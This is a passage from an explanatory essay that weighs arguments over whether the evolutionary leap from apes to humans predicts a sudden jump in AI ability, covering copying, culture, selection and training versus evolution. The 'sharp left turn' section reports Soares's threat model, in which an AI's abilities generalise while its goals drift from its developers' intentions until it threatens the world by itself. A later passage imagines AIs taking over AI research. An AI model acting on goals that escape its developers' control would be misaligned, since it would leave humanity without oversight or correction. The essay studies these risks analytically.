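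A trained neural network is a file, and copying the file copies every skill in it, so p in the formula above is 1 and the chain never ends. A participant in the online discussion contrasts this with the 20 to 30 years it takes to train a human expert. Merging what two AIs have learned separately is much harder than copying, however, and a thousand copies of one AI will share its mistakes. Exact copying makes each skill an AI acquires more valuable, but AIs won't suddenly gain it at a later stage, because computer files could always be copied exactly. It is therefore better evidence that AI will be powerful than that its power will jump.

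Yudkowsky then counters that the first 1 per cent may bring most of the gain. He imagines a society whose success depends on how much thinking its members can pool. In a simple model of his scenario, N people can each use all of their own thinking and a fraction c of everyone else's, so each has access to 1 + c(N − 1) people's worth of thinking.

| Share of others' work that each can use | 1,000 minds | 100 million minds |
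|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 1 per cent | 11 | 1 million |
| All | 1,000 | 100 million |

In a population of a hundred million, sharing just 1 per cent of what each mind learns gives everyone a pool of knowledge about a million times larger than one mind could build alone. Sharing the remaining 99 per cent enlarges that pool only another hundredfold. Even a thousand minds that share 1 per cent have more to draw on than a hundred million that share nothing. Population size also matters, because a thousand minds that share everything still have a smaller pool than a hundred million that share 1 per cent.

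That is a fair reason not to expect AIs to repeat the *ratio* between humans and chimpanzees just by communicating better, but it doesn't show that little gain remains. A hundredfold increase would be enormous, and nearly all the absolute gain comes from the last 99 per cent. The comparison also assumes only a thousand AIs. Just over a million AIs that share perfectly would outdo the hundred million people in the table, and developers can copy an AI much faster than people can raise children.

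Yudkowsky also asks why, if speech and writing brought most of the benefit, the printing press seems to have been followed by even larger returns. The answer is uncertain, because some three centuries separate Gutenberg from the industrial revolution and many other things changed in between. Printing also improved the transmission of knowledge without improving anyone's brain, so if it mattered as much as Yudkowsky suggests, it is evidence for further gains from culture rather than from better individual minds.

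Another one-time gain might be in *generality*, the ability of one mind to handle many kinds of problem, including kinds it was not shaped for. Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* imagines a theorem that any mind at the human level can think anything thinkable, which would leave AIs no further generality to gain. The theorem is inspired by universality in computer science, the principle that even a very simple computer can imitate any other if it has enough time and memory. Yudkowsky replies that an immortal person with endless paper could, in principle, simulate John von Neumann by hand and still not understand linear algebra. A mouse that lived forever would be universal in the same sense. He is right that this kind of universality is almost no guide to what a mind can grasp in practice, and he considers the objection much weaker than the one about communication.

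Yudkowsky accepts that hominins crossed real thresholds. He says every gain is in a sense a one-time gain, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, yet new gains have kept coming. He is less willing to believe that such a young species is 99 per cent of the way over a threshold rather than 10 or 0.03 per cent, and he is extremely sceptical that no thresholds lie ahead. His doubts are reasonable, but the percentages are guesses, and he admits that growth records can hardly confirm or refute such claims. His best reasons for expecting more gains are that an AI could spread to new hardware, rewrite its own code and carry out very long chains of reasoning without error. These reasons concern computers and do not depend on the comparison with chimpanzees.

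## Christiano's reply that evolution was not selecting for what makes humans powerful

Whether humans owe their power mainly to cleverer individuals or to culture, the argument from apes also assumes that natural selection favoured better minds throughout hundreds of millions of years of animal life (premise 4). That history looks like slow progress towards better minds only if this assumption is true, and Christiano denies it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents him as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side of the debate, but his objection is about which abilities evolution had been improving, whereas Hanson's was about whether improvements would spread from one AI to another.

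### What chimpanzees needed to be good at

Christiano's general argument for a gradual takeoff is that people can build a worse version of a powerful AI before they build the better one, and that the worse version would already have most of the effect. Chimpanzees are an awkward counterexample because they are in some sense slightly worse humans, yet they have nothing like a slightly worse civilisation. If the last AI before the decisive one were about as useful as a chimpanzee, people would get very little warning. Christiano called the chimpanzee comparison the best argument he knew for a fast takeoff, though he thought it weak.

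In a passage of "Takeoff speeds" that *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes, Christiano argues that a chimpanzee's success depends very little on making technology, doing science or adding to a store of shared knowledge. He thinks it must depend on them slightly, because otherwise evolution would never have produced humans. But it depends on them so little that nobody should be surprised if simple changes to a chimpanzee would make it far better at all three.

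Field studies fit this description fairly well. *Chimpanzee material culture* calls the technological gap between chimpanzees and human foragers "surprisingly narrow", at least for getting food. The University of Oxford (2025) reported that wild chimpanzees at Gombe, in Tanzania, choose plants with suitable mechanical properties for their termite-fishing tools, and that chimpanzees up to 5,000 kilometres away use some of the same kinds of plant. The human advantage with tools may also be smaller than experiments suggest. In *Technical intelligence and culture*, Boesch, Bombjaková and colleagues (2017) complain that the great majority of studies comparing the two species ignore differences in age, experience and upbringing.

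So the gap seems modest in the tasks chimpanzees rely on to survive and vast in tasks they never needed to do. Christiano's explanation predicts that pattern, but so does the rival explanation that humans acquired a new general ability that adds little to tasks like termite fishing.

Christiano next claims that selection can quickly begin to favour a trait, because the value of a skill changes as a species and its surroundings change. Animal breeding shows how fast a population can respond. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia for tameness, a trait of little use to a wild fox, and within a few decades most foxes in the line sought out human company. Some of the change may have come earlier, since their ancestors had already lived on Canadian fur farms. Tameness is also a much simpler trait than a talent for engineering. Still, the foxes had a great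 deal of unused potential for tameness, which became visible only once breeders selected for it.

Christiano adds that selection has no foresight, so it does not favour a talent for science that only distant descendants could use. He also says that it acts mainly on individuals, who gain only a small part of the benefit their knowledge brings to others. Suppose somebody discovers a better way to store food, and each of the 1,000 people who learn it raises 0.02 more children, for a total of 20. The inventor gains 0.02, plus a share of what relatives gain, which biologists weight by how closely they are related. Ten siblings and grown children, weighted at a half each, add 0.1. Selection for inventiveness therefore responds to only 0.12 of those 20 children, or 0.6 per cent of the benefit. If experimenting took so much time from foraging that the inventor raised over 0.12 fewer children, inventiveness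 would become rarer.

Christiano goes too far when he says that individuals barely benefit from passing knowledge to the next generation. Parents who teach their own children something that helps them survive benefit a good deal in evolutionary terms. Alex Thornton and Katherine McAuliffe showed in 2006 that adult meerkats teach pups to handle scorpions by bringing them dead ones at first, then live ones with the sting removed, and finally intact ones. Selection can evidently favour teaching even in an animal with a small brain. But it undervalues knowledge that mostly helps strangers, which includes most scientific knowledge.

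### An illustration with two traits

Christiano also claims that evolution can produce smooth change on the measure it selects for and very abrupt change on another. The following illustration uses invented figures for fitness and for usefulness, meaning the ability to build and use technology.

In each period, selection makes one improvement. It can add 1 point to a foraging skill *f*, or it can double usefulness *u*, and it makes whichever change raises fitness more. Fitness is

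*f* + *k* log₂ *u*,

where *k* is the number of points that each doubling of usefulness adds. For the first ten periods *k* is zero, so selection improves only foraging. Then the environment changes and *k* rises to 1.1, which makes a doubling of usefulness slightly more valuable than another foraging skill. The last column shows a second population, whose breeder selects for usefulness from the start.

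| Period | Fitness in the wild | Usefulness in the wild | Usefulness under the breeder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 105 | 1 | 32 |
| 10 | 110 | 1 | 1,024 |
| 11 | 111.1 | 2 | 2,048 |
| 15 | 115.5 | 32 | 32,768 |
| 20 | 121 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

Fitness in the wild rises by 1 point a period and then by 1.1, a change barely noticeable on a graph. Usefulness stays flat for ten periods and then grows a thousandfold in the next ten. A forecaster who extended the trend at period 10 would have missed all of that growth. The breeder's animals improve by the same steps and at the same pace, but their usefulness follows a steady trend from the beginning.

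Christiano thinks AI developers resemble the breeder because they want useful systems at every stage. He expects them to adopt whatever makes a system useful as soon as they can, so nothing in AI would correspond to the moment when *k* stops being zero. He grants that something similar often happens while a single network is training, but denies that it happens to the field as a whole.

The illustration assumes that usefulness can double at every step, which makes its last column smooth. If instead one change multiplied usefulness by 1,000 and anything short of it achieved almost nothing, the breeder would also see a long flat line followed by a sudden rise. Someone who knew only the history of the wild population could not tell which case was true.

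### How much one leap can prove

Christiano also makes the point in terms of *prior probability*, which is how likely a hypothesis seemed before a given piece of evidence came in. He says the prior probability of his explanation limits how much anyone can learn from the human case about the nature of intelligence.

To see why, call the abrupt rise of humans D, the hypothesis that intelligence inherently comes in jumps J, and Christiano's story of changing selection S. Assume that S would produce D whether or not J is true, and that S is equally likely either way. Then even if intelligence does not come in jumps, the chance of seeing an abrupt rise is at least P(S). If intelligence does come in jumps, the chance of seeing one is at most 1. The strength of the evidence for J is the ratio of these two chances, so

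P(D | J) / P(D | not J) ≤ 1 / P(S).

The table applies this limit to someone who initially gives J a probability of 20 per cent.

| Prior probability of changing selection | Greatest possible strength of the evidence | Highest justified belief in J |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 to 1 | 33% |
| 10% | 10 to 1 | 71% |
| 2% | 50 to 1 | 93% |

The leap from apes is weak evidence if selection was likely to change in this way, but it could be very strong evidence if such a change was far-fetched. Yudkowsky answered in the 2021 debate that theories specific enough to explain away the few awkward cases often have low priors. He has a point, because S requires more than selection pressures changing over time, which is nearly certain. It also requires that they changed enough on the human line to turn a flat trend into a steep one, and that plenty of improvements were within reach when they did. Knowing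 the outcome also makes it hard to judge how likely that was.

### What biologists think selection favoured

The fossil record shows that hominin brains tripled in size with little change in body size. This rules out one extreme reading of Christiano, that hominin brains improved by pure accident. BrainFacts' *Brain Evolution* quotes the scientist Chet Sherwood: "Brains don't just do that for no reason in evolution." Brains use a lot of energy, so larger ones must have brought some advantage, though biologists disagree about which.

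Social accounts explain brain growth by the difficulty of living with other clever animals. In the 1990s the anthropologist Robin Dunbar found that primates with a relatively large neocortex tend to live in larger groups, and argued that brains grew because individuals had to keep track of more relationships. Others emphasise deception and rivalry, as Yudkowsky did in his account of the cascade.

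Ecological accounts give more weight to food. Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species in 2017 and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. Fruit eaters had larger brains than leaf eaters, perhaps because fruit is harder to find and its locations are harder to remember, though a richer diet can also supply the energy a larger brain needs.

Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner (2018) tried to weigh the social and ecological pressures with a mathematical model of how an animal divides its energy between brain, body and reproduction. The model produced brains and bodies of human size when about 60 per cent of the challenges were ecological ones that people faced alone, 30 per cent required cooperation, and 10 per cent were competition between groups. Competition between individuals seemed not to matter. The percentages depend on the model's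 assumptions, but they are evidence against the view that human brains grew large mainly because people had to outwit one another.

According to cultural accounts, brains grew because there was more and more worth learning. Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2018) modelled populations in which larger brains store more knowledge and knowledge improves survival. Under some conditions, brains and knowledge both grew, because more knowledge made a large brain more valuable and larger brains let the population keep more knowledge.

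Of these, the cultural account fits Christiano's argument best, since it explains why selection for learning from others would be weak in a species that knows little and then strengthen. The social and ecological accounts fit it less well. Monkeys and apes have had rivals to outwit and fruit to find for tens of millions of years, so evolution was probably favouring some kind of intelligence for much longer than he suggests. His claim still stands if it concerns only the particular mix of abilities that supports technology, because the intelligence needed to find fruit need not be the kind needed for metallurgy. It is wrong if he means that apes were under no selection for intelligence at all.

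Even the growth of the brain might have been a by-product. A later model by González-Forero (2024) reproduced the tripling of hominin brain size without direct selection for it. Selection in the model favoured fertility, and development linked higher fertility to larger brains when people lived in a difficult environment and could learn from one another. If something like that happened, the measure humans care most about changed enormously while selection acted on another, as in the illustration. This is only one model, though, and other researchers think selection acted on brains directly.

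No account gives a firm date for the change in selection that Christiano's argument requires. Brains grew faster in later hominins than in *Australopithecus africanus*, but either strengthening selection or steady selection acting on increasingly rewarding improvements would produce that pattern. No change in genetic selection can explain farming or industry, which appeared after brains had stopped growing. By then people were already selecting tools and methods partly for their usefulness, without any need for genetic change, yet progress was still extremely slow for most of this later period.

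### Von Neumann's ordinary-sized brain

A reader of Christiano's post suggested a version of the argument that compares humans with each other instead of with chimpanzees. John von Neumann made major contributions to quantum mechanics, game theory and the design of computers, yet his brain was about the same size as those of people who could contribute nothing to these fields. Christiano's reply does not explain this gap, because evolution did not select von Neumann and ordinary people for different ways of life.

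Christiano replied that his argument still applies to differences between people, but less strongly, because evolution has come closer to selecting for technical aptitude in humans than it ever did in chimpanzees. He added that the lesson depends on where such differences come from. Katja Grace of AI Impacts has proposed that they may come largely from *mutational load*, the slightly harmful mutations that arise in every generation and that selection removes only slowly. On this view, von Neumann had the same basic design as other people but with unusually few faults, so his example shows how easily faults can impair a mind rather than how easily someone could improve a sound one. This would be only slightly reassuring about AI, since removing a hidden fault from an AI system might also produce a large gain.

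Christiano then compared intelligence with running. In one half-marathon, the standard deviation of finishing times was more than 10 per cent of the total. He took von Neumann to be about four standard deviations above average, which one person in 30,000 reaches on a bell curve. A runner that far above average would be about 50 per cent faster than the average runner. So if turning an ordinary mind into von Neumann's were as hard as making a car 50 per cent faster, one could estimate how long it would take from the history of the land speed record.

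The record had risen by 50 per cent about every eight years, much faster than Christiano had expected. If information technology improves ten times as fast as industry, the step from an average person to von Neumann would take about ten months. Christiano admitted that the comparison "appears to undermine my point" and said he no longer thought it was a good one, but he left it in because the result had surprised him.

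He was right to distrust it. Standard deviations measure how much people differ, which doesn't tell us how hard it is to build a capable AI, just as the spread of finishing times in a race doesn't tell us how hard it is to build a fast car. A more direct test is how long machines have taken to cross the human range at particular tasks. Grace found that in chess they took about fifty years to go from beating the worst players to beating the best. Progress at other tasks may be much faster, but chess shows that a small difference between two human brains can correspond to decades of engineering.

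### Could breeders have given apes culture?

Ngo tests Christiano's explanation by asking whether simple changes to chimpanzees or other animals would make them much better at accumulating culture. If evolution had simply not been selecting for this ability, such changes ought to exist. He puts the chance that they do at 50 per cent.

He thinks chimpanzees have good general skills, such as memory, and good social skills, such as reading emotions. But they lack the cultural skills of language, imitation and teaching. Even parrots, which can pronounce words, have nothing like a simple language of their own. Ngo considers three explanations and estimates how likely each is to be the main one.

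| Why other animals lack advanced cultural skills | Ngo's estimate | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| The skills are of little use without near-human general and social skills | 40% | Usefulness may rise abruptly once other abilities are in place |
| Selection did not directly favour them | 45% | The ape record is a poor guide to systems that people select for usefulness |
| They are too complex to evolve without those other skills | 15% | Important abilities may arrive quickly once their prerequisites exist |

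The 40 per cent estimate rests partly on the work on copying errors and partly on Dunbar's work, since culture may be much more useful to an animal that meets many others. The 45 per cent estimate rests on the difficulty of starting a practice that takes two. A speaker gains nothing without a listener, listeners risk being lied to, and honest speakers risk getting nothing in return. Ngo is not sure how much these obstacles matter, because animals have evolved many kinds of altruism despite them, often starting among relatives. The biologist Kevin Laland suggests that language started among relatives too. Ngo still slightly favours this explanation, because he can imagine a few thousand years of strong artificial selection giving chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

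For the remaining 15 per cent, Ngo points to the ease with which infants pick up language. If that ability grew out of earlier improvements in general thinking, chimpanzees may have been unable to acquire it, however strongly evolution favoured it. Ngo considers Christiano's explanation the most likely single one, but he gives a combined 55 per cent to explanations that would make a rapid rise in AI capability more likely.

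Ngo also looks for other cases in which evolution missed something important for a long time. Two possible examples are multicellular life and the Cambrian explosion, a burst of new animal forms about 540 million years ago. He mentions invasive species and runaway sexual selection too, but thinks they are better described as changes in what selection favors. Rabbits multiplied in Australia because they had arrived somewhere new, without first evolving any improvements. These smaller cases therefore seem to fit the pattern Christiano describes.

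One reader thought a "yes" to Ngo's question would support Christiano, because evolution would have overlooked an easy improvement, while another thought it would support a fast takeoff, because small changes to a mind could bring large gains. In the discussion under *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo clarified that by a simple change he meant one that about 100,000 years of moderate selection for the beginnings of culture could produce, without any increase in brain size or social skill. In Yudkowsky's example, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage takes 22,000 years to spread. At that rate, there would be time for about four such mutations one after another, or for many more at once.

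Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought the question missed the point. He said simple changes must have existed, or humans could not have evolved, but the target of selection is what matters. Evolution rewarded reproduction, and the beginnings of culture did little to help an individual reproduce, whereas developers reward usefulness, and culture is useful. Shah would expect a continuous takeoff even if developers searched as clumsily as evolution did, provided they kept judging their systems by usefulness.

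He gave himself as an example. Suppose he studies physics for years and then needs abstract algebra for a problem in general relativity. He learns it unusually fast because of the mathematics he already knows. A graph would show a sudden jump in his ability in algebra but not in physics. It would be odd to call this an oversight in his education, since he had never been trying to learn algebra. Shah similarly objected to saying that evolution had overlooked culture, and preferred to talk only about what was and wasn't under selection.

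Ngo replied that culture did eventually help humans reproduce, so it is legitimate to say either that evolution was not selecting for culture or that it was doing a poor job of selecting for reproduction. Shah agreed that the second description isn't false but thought it useless for prediction. He asked Ngo whether a monkey that acquired a little culture through a mutation would have more offspring.

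That question makes Ngo's two leading explanations hard to distinguish. If a monkey's companions know nothing worth copying, a talent for copying is of little use to it, so selection does not favour the talent. Biologists could observe this and still disagree about whether to call culture neglected or premature. The explanations would differ only if a breeder rewarded culture before it was useful enough for natural selection to favour it.

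Ngo had imagined such breeders earlier in the exchange to make his own question more intuitive. In each generation, the breeders select the monkeys that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Ngo asked whether these monkeys would advance much more steadily than human ancestors did. Shah said they would, as long as the breeders could reward early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting a leap similar to the human one. Neither could offer much evidence, because nobody has run a similar experiment.

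Shah is right that a change of target breaks the inference from apes to AI, but selecting for the right target doesn't guarantee steady progress. If one change multiplied usefulness by 1,000 and nothing short of it helped, breeders selecting for usefulness would still wait a long time and then see a jump. Shah conceded that arguments about whether the possible changes are distributed this way are difficult, but he didn't think Christiano's reply depended on them.

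### Nobody selected for nuclear engineers

Yudkowsky did not at first see how Christiano's point, that evolution was not selecting for skill at science and engineering, answered the observation that hominins became good at them so quickly. In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, which records his early reaction to work by Grace, he says the connection is "not intuitive to me".

In 2021 he answered the chimpanzee section of "Takeoff speeds". He argued that building the first nuclear plant took physics, chemistry, metallurgy and many other fields that none of our ancestors had needed, so natural selection could not have prepared an animal for each one separately. In his view, chimpanzees are nearly useless at such work because they lack general intelligence, which humans gained through selection for chipping flint handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans. The resulting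 brain could also master nuclear engineering once it had the necessary knowledge, without any new biological parts.

Yudkowsky thinks the human leap shows something about minds in general, regardless of what evolution was selecting for. Natural selection adds a few genes at a time to an animal that already functions, so if humans gained access to so many fields at once, a fairly small addition to an ape's brain must be able to open them all. He calls Christiano's reply an argument from ignorance. As he reconstructs it, developers will work differently from evolution, so things may go differently, and since nobody knows how, everyone can go back to expecting smooth progress.

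The complaint is unfair if Christiano is only rebutting Yudkowsky's argument. If Yudkowsky cites the human leap as evidence that AI will leap, Christiano needs only to show that the leap could easily have happened for a reason that does not apply to AI. He does not have to know what AI will do. But he also forecasts that progress in usefulness is much more likely to be linear when people select for it, and here the complaint is fair, because the forecast needs evidence from outside human evolution. He draws that evidence from the record of other technologies, which have usually improved gradually.

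Yudkowsky wanted more than this. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he had tried to work out which curves relating effort to intelligence could have produced the hominin record. He challenged Christiano to propose curves that explain the human leap, then show how they would combine when people build AI. Christiano's section offers no such curves. But Yudkowsky could not distinguish mildly rising returns from mildly falling ones in his own paper, so he was asking for more precision than he had achieved himself.

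He also conceded that, since evolution never selected for generality in either apes or humans, generality should develop at least somewhat differently when developers do aim for it. His examples from the time were MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered many games, and GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. He considered both broader than an animal at a comparable stage but shallower than a chimpanzee, because gradient descent could pick up superficial patterns from far more data than any animal encounters. He thought it plausible that the first AI with general abilities would have a simpler mind than the apes that evolved into humans.

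Christiano went further in a podcast interview, saying it was conceivable that a mind no smarter than a crow would beat humans at science and engineering if someone had designed it for that work. The AI equivalent of a chimpanzee would then have very different abilities from a chimpanzee. He guessed that such a system would have given its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else in the world of 2018.

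### From a possible design to a sudden arrival

Yudkowsky's argument about nuclear engineering mainly supports the claim that some designs close to an ape's brain can do vastly more. The human species is nearly proof of this, and Christiano had already accepted it when he wrote that simple changes might make chimpanzees much better at technology. Even the claim that evolution was hardly selecting for general intelligence divides the two sides less than it seems to. A colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI recalled that they had used it themselves to explain why they expect a *fast* takeoff. If evolution produced human minds while hardly selecting for general intelligence, people who are trying to build it might get something better sooner than expected.

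They disagree about whether developers will find such a design abruptly. That would require the design to be easy to build from what developers already have, and the systems just before it to be much less useful. A design that is easy to reach through many intermediate versions, each somewhat more useful than the last, would arrive gradually.

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* uses evolution's small steps to argue that a jump is likely, not just possible. It reasons that if a process that changes an animal only slightly in each generation still produced a rapid rise in ability, it must have gone over some "cliffs", places where a tiny change in design makes a great difference. It adds that developers who aim directly at intelligence would be even more likely to find cliffs, because methods that follow the steepest path lead to steep places. A commenter on the essay argued more simply that if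 evolution stumbled on intelligence while optimising for something else, people can stumble on it too.

Another commenter answered that, on Christiano's account, evolution did not select for intelligence until recently, so the long time it took to produce intelligence is no evidence about whether the path there contains sudden jumps. Once selection began to favour intelligence, progress could have been fast by evolutionary standards and still gradual. Fossil skulls are consistent with this reply, since average brain volume grew very little per generation. However, the essay is right that selecting for intelligence does not remove discontinuities if they exist.

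Yudkowsky's direct evidence for abruptness is his claim that evolution's path did not pass through minds that generalised 95 per cent as well as human ones and had 10 per cent of the impact. He reckons that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the brain technology and nowhere near 10 per cent of the effect on the world. But chimpanzees are not our ancestors. The hominins on the path to humans are extinct, and some do look intermediate. Yudkowsky remarked in the same debate that evolution can produce *Homo erectus*, "a slightly worse human", before it produces a human. *Homo erectus* made better tools than any chimpanzee and spread from Africa as far as Java.

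*Homo erectus* never got a tenth of the way to the Moon, but neither did *Homo sapiens* for almost all of its history, despite having brains much like those of the people who eventually went. An extinct species' effect on the world is therefore a poor measure of how well its members could generalise. To know whether the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* was a jump in the sense that matters for AI, we would have to know how useful *Homo erectus* could have been in a world that already had schools, factories and written instructions. Christiano's forecast requires that it would have been quite useful, and Yudkowsky's that it would have been hardly useful at all.

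## Whether training an AI resembles evolution or learning within a lifetime

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about what natural selection favoured, but both compare it with the work of AI developers, and Premise 5 depends on that comparison. Natural selection shapes the human mind by changing the genome over many generations, and the brain then learns from experience during a single life. Training a neural network could correspond to either process. If it corresponds to evolution, an AI might at some point begin to learn for itself far faster than training taught it, just as humans began to learn far faster than evolution had improved them. If it corresponds to learning within a lifetime, AI may have no such speed-up still to come.

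### The sharp left turn

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicts that an AI will one day generalise far enough beyond its training to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, and so threaten the world more or less by itself. He calls this the *sharp left turn*. He cites the Moon landing as a precedent, because brains that evolution had shaped for other purposes could already learn rocket engineering. Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about nuclear engineering.

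The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* stresses that a human brain is three or four times larger than a chimpanzee's. Soares's earlier argument doesn't depend on brain size, or even on the change to the brain having been small. He thinks that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to reason accurately, so a system that keeps improving at such tasks tends to develop general abilities. Natural selection produced these abilities without foresight, which he takes as a sign that the tendency is strong. The argument also doesn't require an AI that redesigns itself, since humans outdo every other animal without being able to do that.

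The prediction also concerns safety. Soares sees nothing comparable that would pull an AI's goals towards those its developers intended, so he expects the methods that kept weaker systems obedient to fail just as AI abilities spread. Apes evolved appetites for food and sex because these led to offspring, but once humans could reason about reproduction, they kept the appetites and invented contraception.

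Soares cites as evidence of abruptness that human machines sharply raised the records animals had set for speed, altitude and cargo. Those increases came with engines, some 300,000 years after *Homo sapiens* appeared, so they are evidence about accumulated knowledge at least as much as about general reasoning. He knows that critics credit culture with the human leap, but he declines to argue the point there.

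### What death erases

Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) develops the objection about culture into a detailed mechanism. The essay won a $50,000 first prize in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and the prize prompted some of the replies.

Pope starts with one generation of an ordinary animal. Its members learn throughout their lives, and what they learned is lost when they die. Evolution adjusts the genome once a generation, while each brain adjusts itself constantly. Pope assumes two small adjustments a second, which he considers conservative. Over a 20-year generation, a brain would then make about 1.2 billion adjustments for every one that evolution makes.

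Culture lets people keep part of this learning. Suppose a brain makes *n* adjustments in a generation and a fraction *f* of what it learns survives in the culture. If an adjustment to a brain contributes as much information as an adjustment to the genome, culture accumulates information *nf* times as fast as evolution does. Pope supposes that only one part in 10,000 survives, and calculates that culture would still advance roughly 100,000 times faster than genes. In his view, brains had been improving smoothly all along, and human ability grew explosively because learning that had previously been lost began to accumulate.

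A developer who wanted to recreate those conditions would have to train millions of small networks from scratch, delete each one once it had learned something, and keep only a slight change to the recipe for the next batch. Nobody does this because it would waste computing power. Developers put most of their compute into one large training run, and the network's settings retain what it learns. On Pope's account, AI has therefore already made its sharp left turn, and there is no billion-to-one gap left to close.

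He grants that developers usually train each new model from scratch, discarding the work that went into the last one. But each leading model uses several times as much compute as its predecessor, which limits how much they could save by reusing that work. If every model used ten times as much compute as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used about 11 per cent as much as the newest.

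Pope also looks at experiments that, like evolution, have an inner and an outer learning process. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times more compute on the inner process than on the outer one, but other researchers later removed nearly all of the inner process and got about the same performance. Pope compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, and argues that other carmakers have nothing to learn from its accidents.

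The figure of 100,000 is hard to reconcile with the archaeological record. At that rate, one generation of culture would achieve as much as 100,000 generations of genetic change, or two million years of evolution. Yet if Paige and Perreault's date for the start of cumulative culture is right, people accumulated knowledge for almost 600,000 years before anyone farmed. Either early people kept far less than one part in 10,000 of what they learned, or an adjustment to a brain achieves much less than an adjustment to a genome. If they kept one part in a million, the advantage shrinks to about 1,200. Pope's mechanism can explain why culture eventually overtook genetic change, but people seem to have stopped losing most of what they learned only gradually. A commenter on the essay asked why farming societies then pulled so far ahead of other people who already had culture, which the mechanism doesn't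 readily explain.

Pope does not rule out a fast takeoff, and he names two developments that could cause one. AIs might contribute to AI research, with progress accelerating sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. AIs might also seek out new training data, for instance by running cycles of biological experiments much faster than human scientists can. He expects either development to bring a smaller relative jump than culture brought to humans, because neither would suddenly release a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than the one before. Researchers can also study early forms of both in existing systems.

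### Did evolution leave so much unused?

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit (2023), in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, disputes the biology, arguing that animals inherit a good deal besides genes. They copy their parents, acquire useful microbes from them and live in surroundings that earlier generations altered, as young beavers do behind an old dam. Passing on what one has learned is so useful that ways of doing it have evolved repeatedly. Kulveit is therefore suspicious of the claim that animals would have gained enormously from doing more of it, yet did not evolve to do so.

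Pope replied in the comments on Kulveit's essay that these other channels are full. Suppose genetic change adds one unit of useful information per generation. If parents can also pass on at most 50 units of what they have learned, then after 1,000 generations their descendants have 1,050 units instead of 1,000, and the lead stays at 50. If each generation can instead add 50 learned units to everything it inherited, the total is 51,000. On this view, humans are exceptional because the amount they can pass on keeps growing.

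Kulveit replied that capacity was probably never the limit. In two regions of a monkey's brain, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey acts and when it watches another monkey do the same thing. He thinks these *mirror neurons* could carry a great deal of information from parent to offspring, and that monkeys don't pass on more because the benefit would have been too small to justify it. Mirror neurons are weak evidence for this, since macaques have them but imitate poorly. But if he is right, something must have made additional learning more valuable to human ancestors, and Pope's mechanism does not explain what.

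Kulveit offers several possible explanations for the leap. Ideas may have begun to multiply, like the neutrons in Yudkowsky's reactor, once each one reached more than one new person on average before its holder forgot it or died. Or language may have worked like a modem, which immediately lets a telephone wire carry much more data than a conversation uses, with no change to the wire. In his most extreme illustration, an animal gains a 50 per cent advantage in fitness by repeating a particular magic phrase 128 bits long. Its ancestors could easily have passed on 128 bits but never found the right ones, so progress would be flat until the discovery and sudden afterwards.

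Studying living people won't settle which of these happened. Human children absorb culture far better than young chimpanzees do, but about ten thousand generations of humans have lived in cultures where this ability was an advantage, so it may be a result of the leap rather than its cause. Chihuahuas differ greatly from wolves, as Kulveit points out, but nobody thinks their ancestors became dogs because they were unusually harmless.

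Pope concludes that if we understand the mechanism behind the human leap, and it does not apply to AI, then the leap is irrelevant to forecasts about AI. Kulveit denies that we understand the mechanism. He shares Pope's distrust of strong conclusions from human evolution, so his argument only prevents anyone from ruling out a discontinuity on these grounds and does not restore the case for one. He adds, however, that if AI ever had something like the start of culture, that would point towards a discontinuity.

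He suspects that AI has wasteful gaps too. In 2023, anything new a user explained to GPT-4 was lost when they opened a new conversation. Transferring what one model has learned to another is also inefficient, because developers typically have the first model write a large amount of text and then train the second on it. A more direct method might let AIs share what they have learned more efficiently, much as the modem let existing telephone wires carry computer data.

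### What an explained case can prove

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects to the words "no evidence". He argues that if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, with no sudden gain in ability, people would surely be less worried about a sudden jump in AI, so the sudden gain that did occur must make such a jump at least a little more likely in their estimate.

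Pope replies that the imagined history is close to impossible. He puts the chance of a human leap at about 1 even if minds have no general tendency to make leaps, because the leap was bound to follow once brains could keep what they learned. In his view, the leap is therefore not evidence for either side, since it would almost certainly have happened with or without such a tendency.

The limit that applied to Christiano's explanation applies here too. If someone starts with a 20 per cent probability that intelligence inherently comes in jumps, and is 90 per cent sure that the end of waste would have produced the human leap by itself, the leap can raise that 20 per cent to 22 per cent at most. Mowshowitz is right that "no evidence" is too strong, but the correction is tiny unless there is serious doubt about Pope's mechanism. Kulveit's objections therefore matter more to the argument than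 Mowshowitz's logic.

Mowshowitz also complains that Pope's standard would rule out nearly every historical comparison, since no two cases have exactly the same causes. Pope answers that most pairs of facts have no bearing on each other, such as the dust on his pillow and North Korea's nuclear programme. That example is unfair, because evolution and AI training both produce capable minds through many small improvements. Pope's better answer is that a shared cause can have different effects. More steps of learning lead to more progress in both cases, but in AI this implies that existing trends will continue as developers add compute, while in human evolution it implies an explosion, because culture suddenly made far more learning count.

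In this exchange, Pope says culture sped up learning by about nine orders of magnitude, or a billion to one. That figure ignores losses, and his essay's estimate of how much learning culture retains would lower it to five orders of magnitude. Mowshowitz doesn't see why a particular number should matter. He argues that if AIs took over AI research, a much smaller speed-up could still take them from human ability to vast superintelligence within a few years, after an industrial age that lasted centuries.

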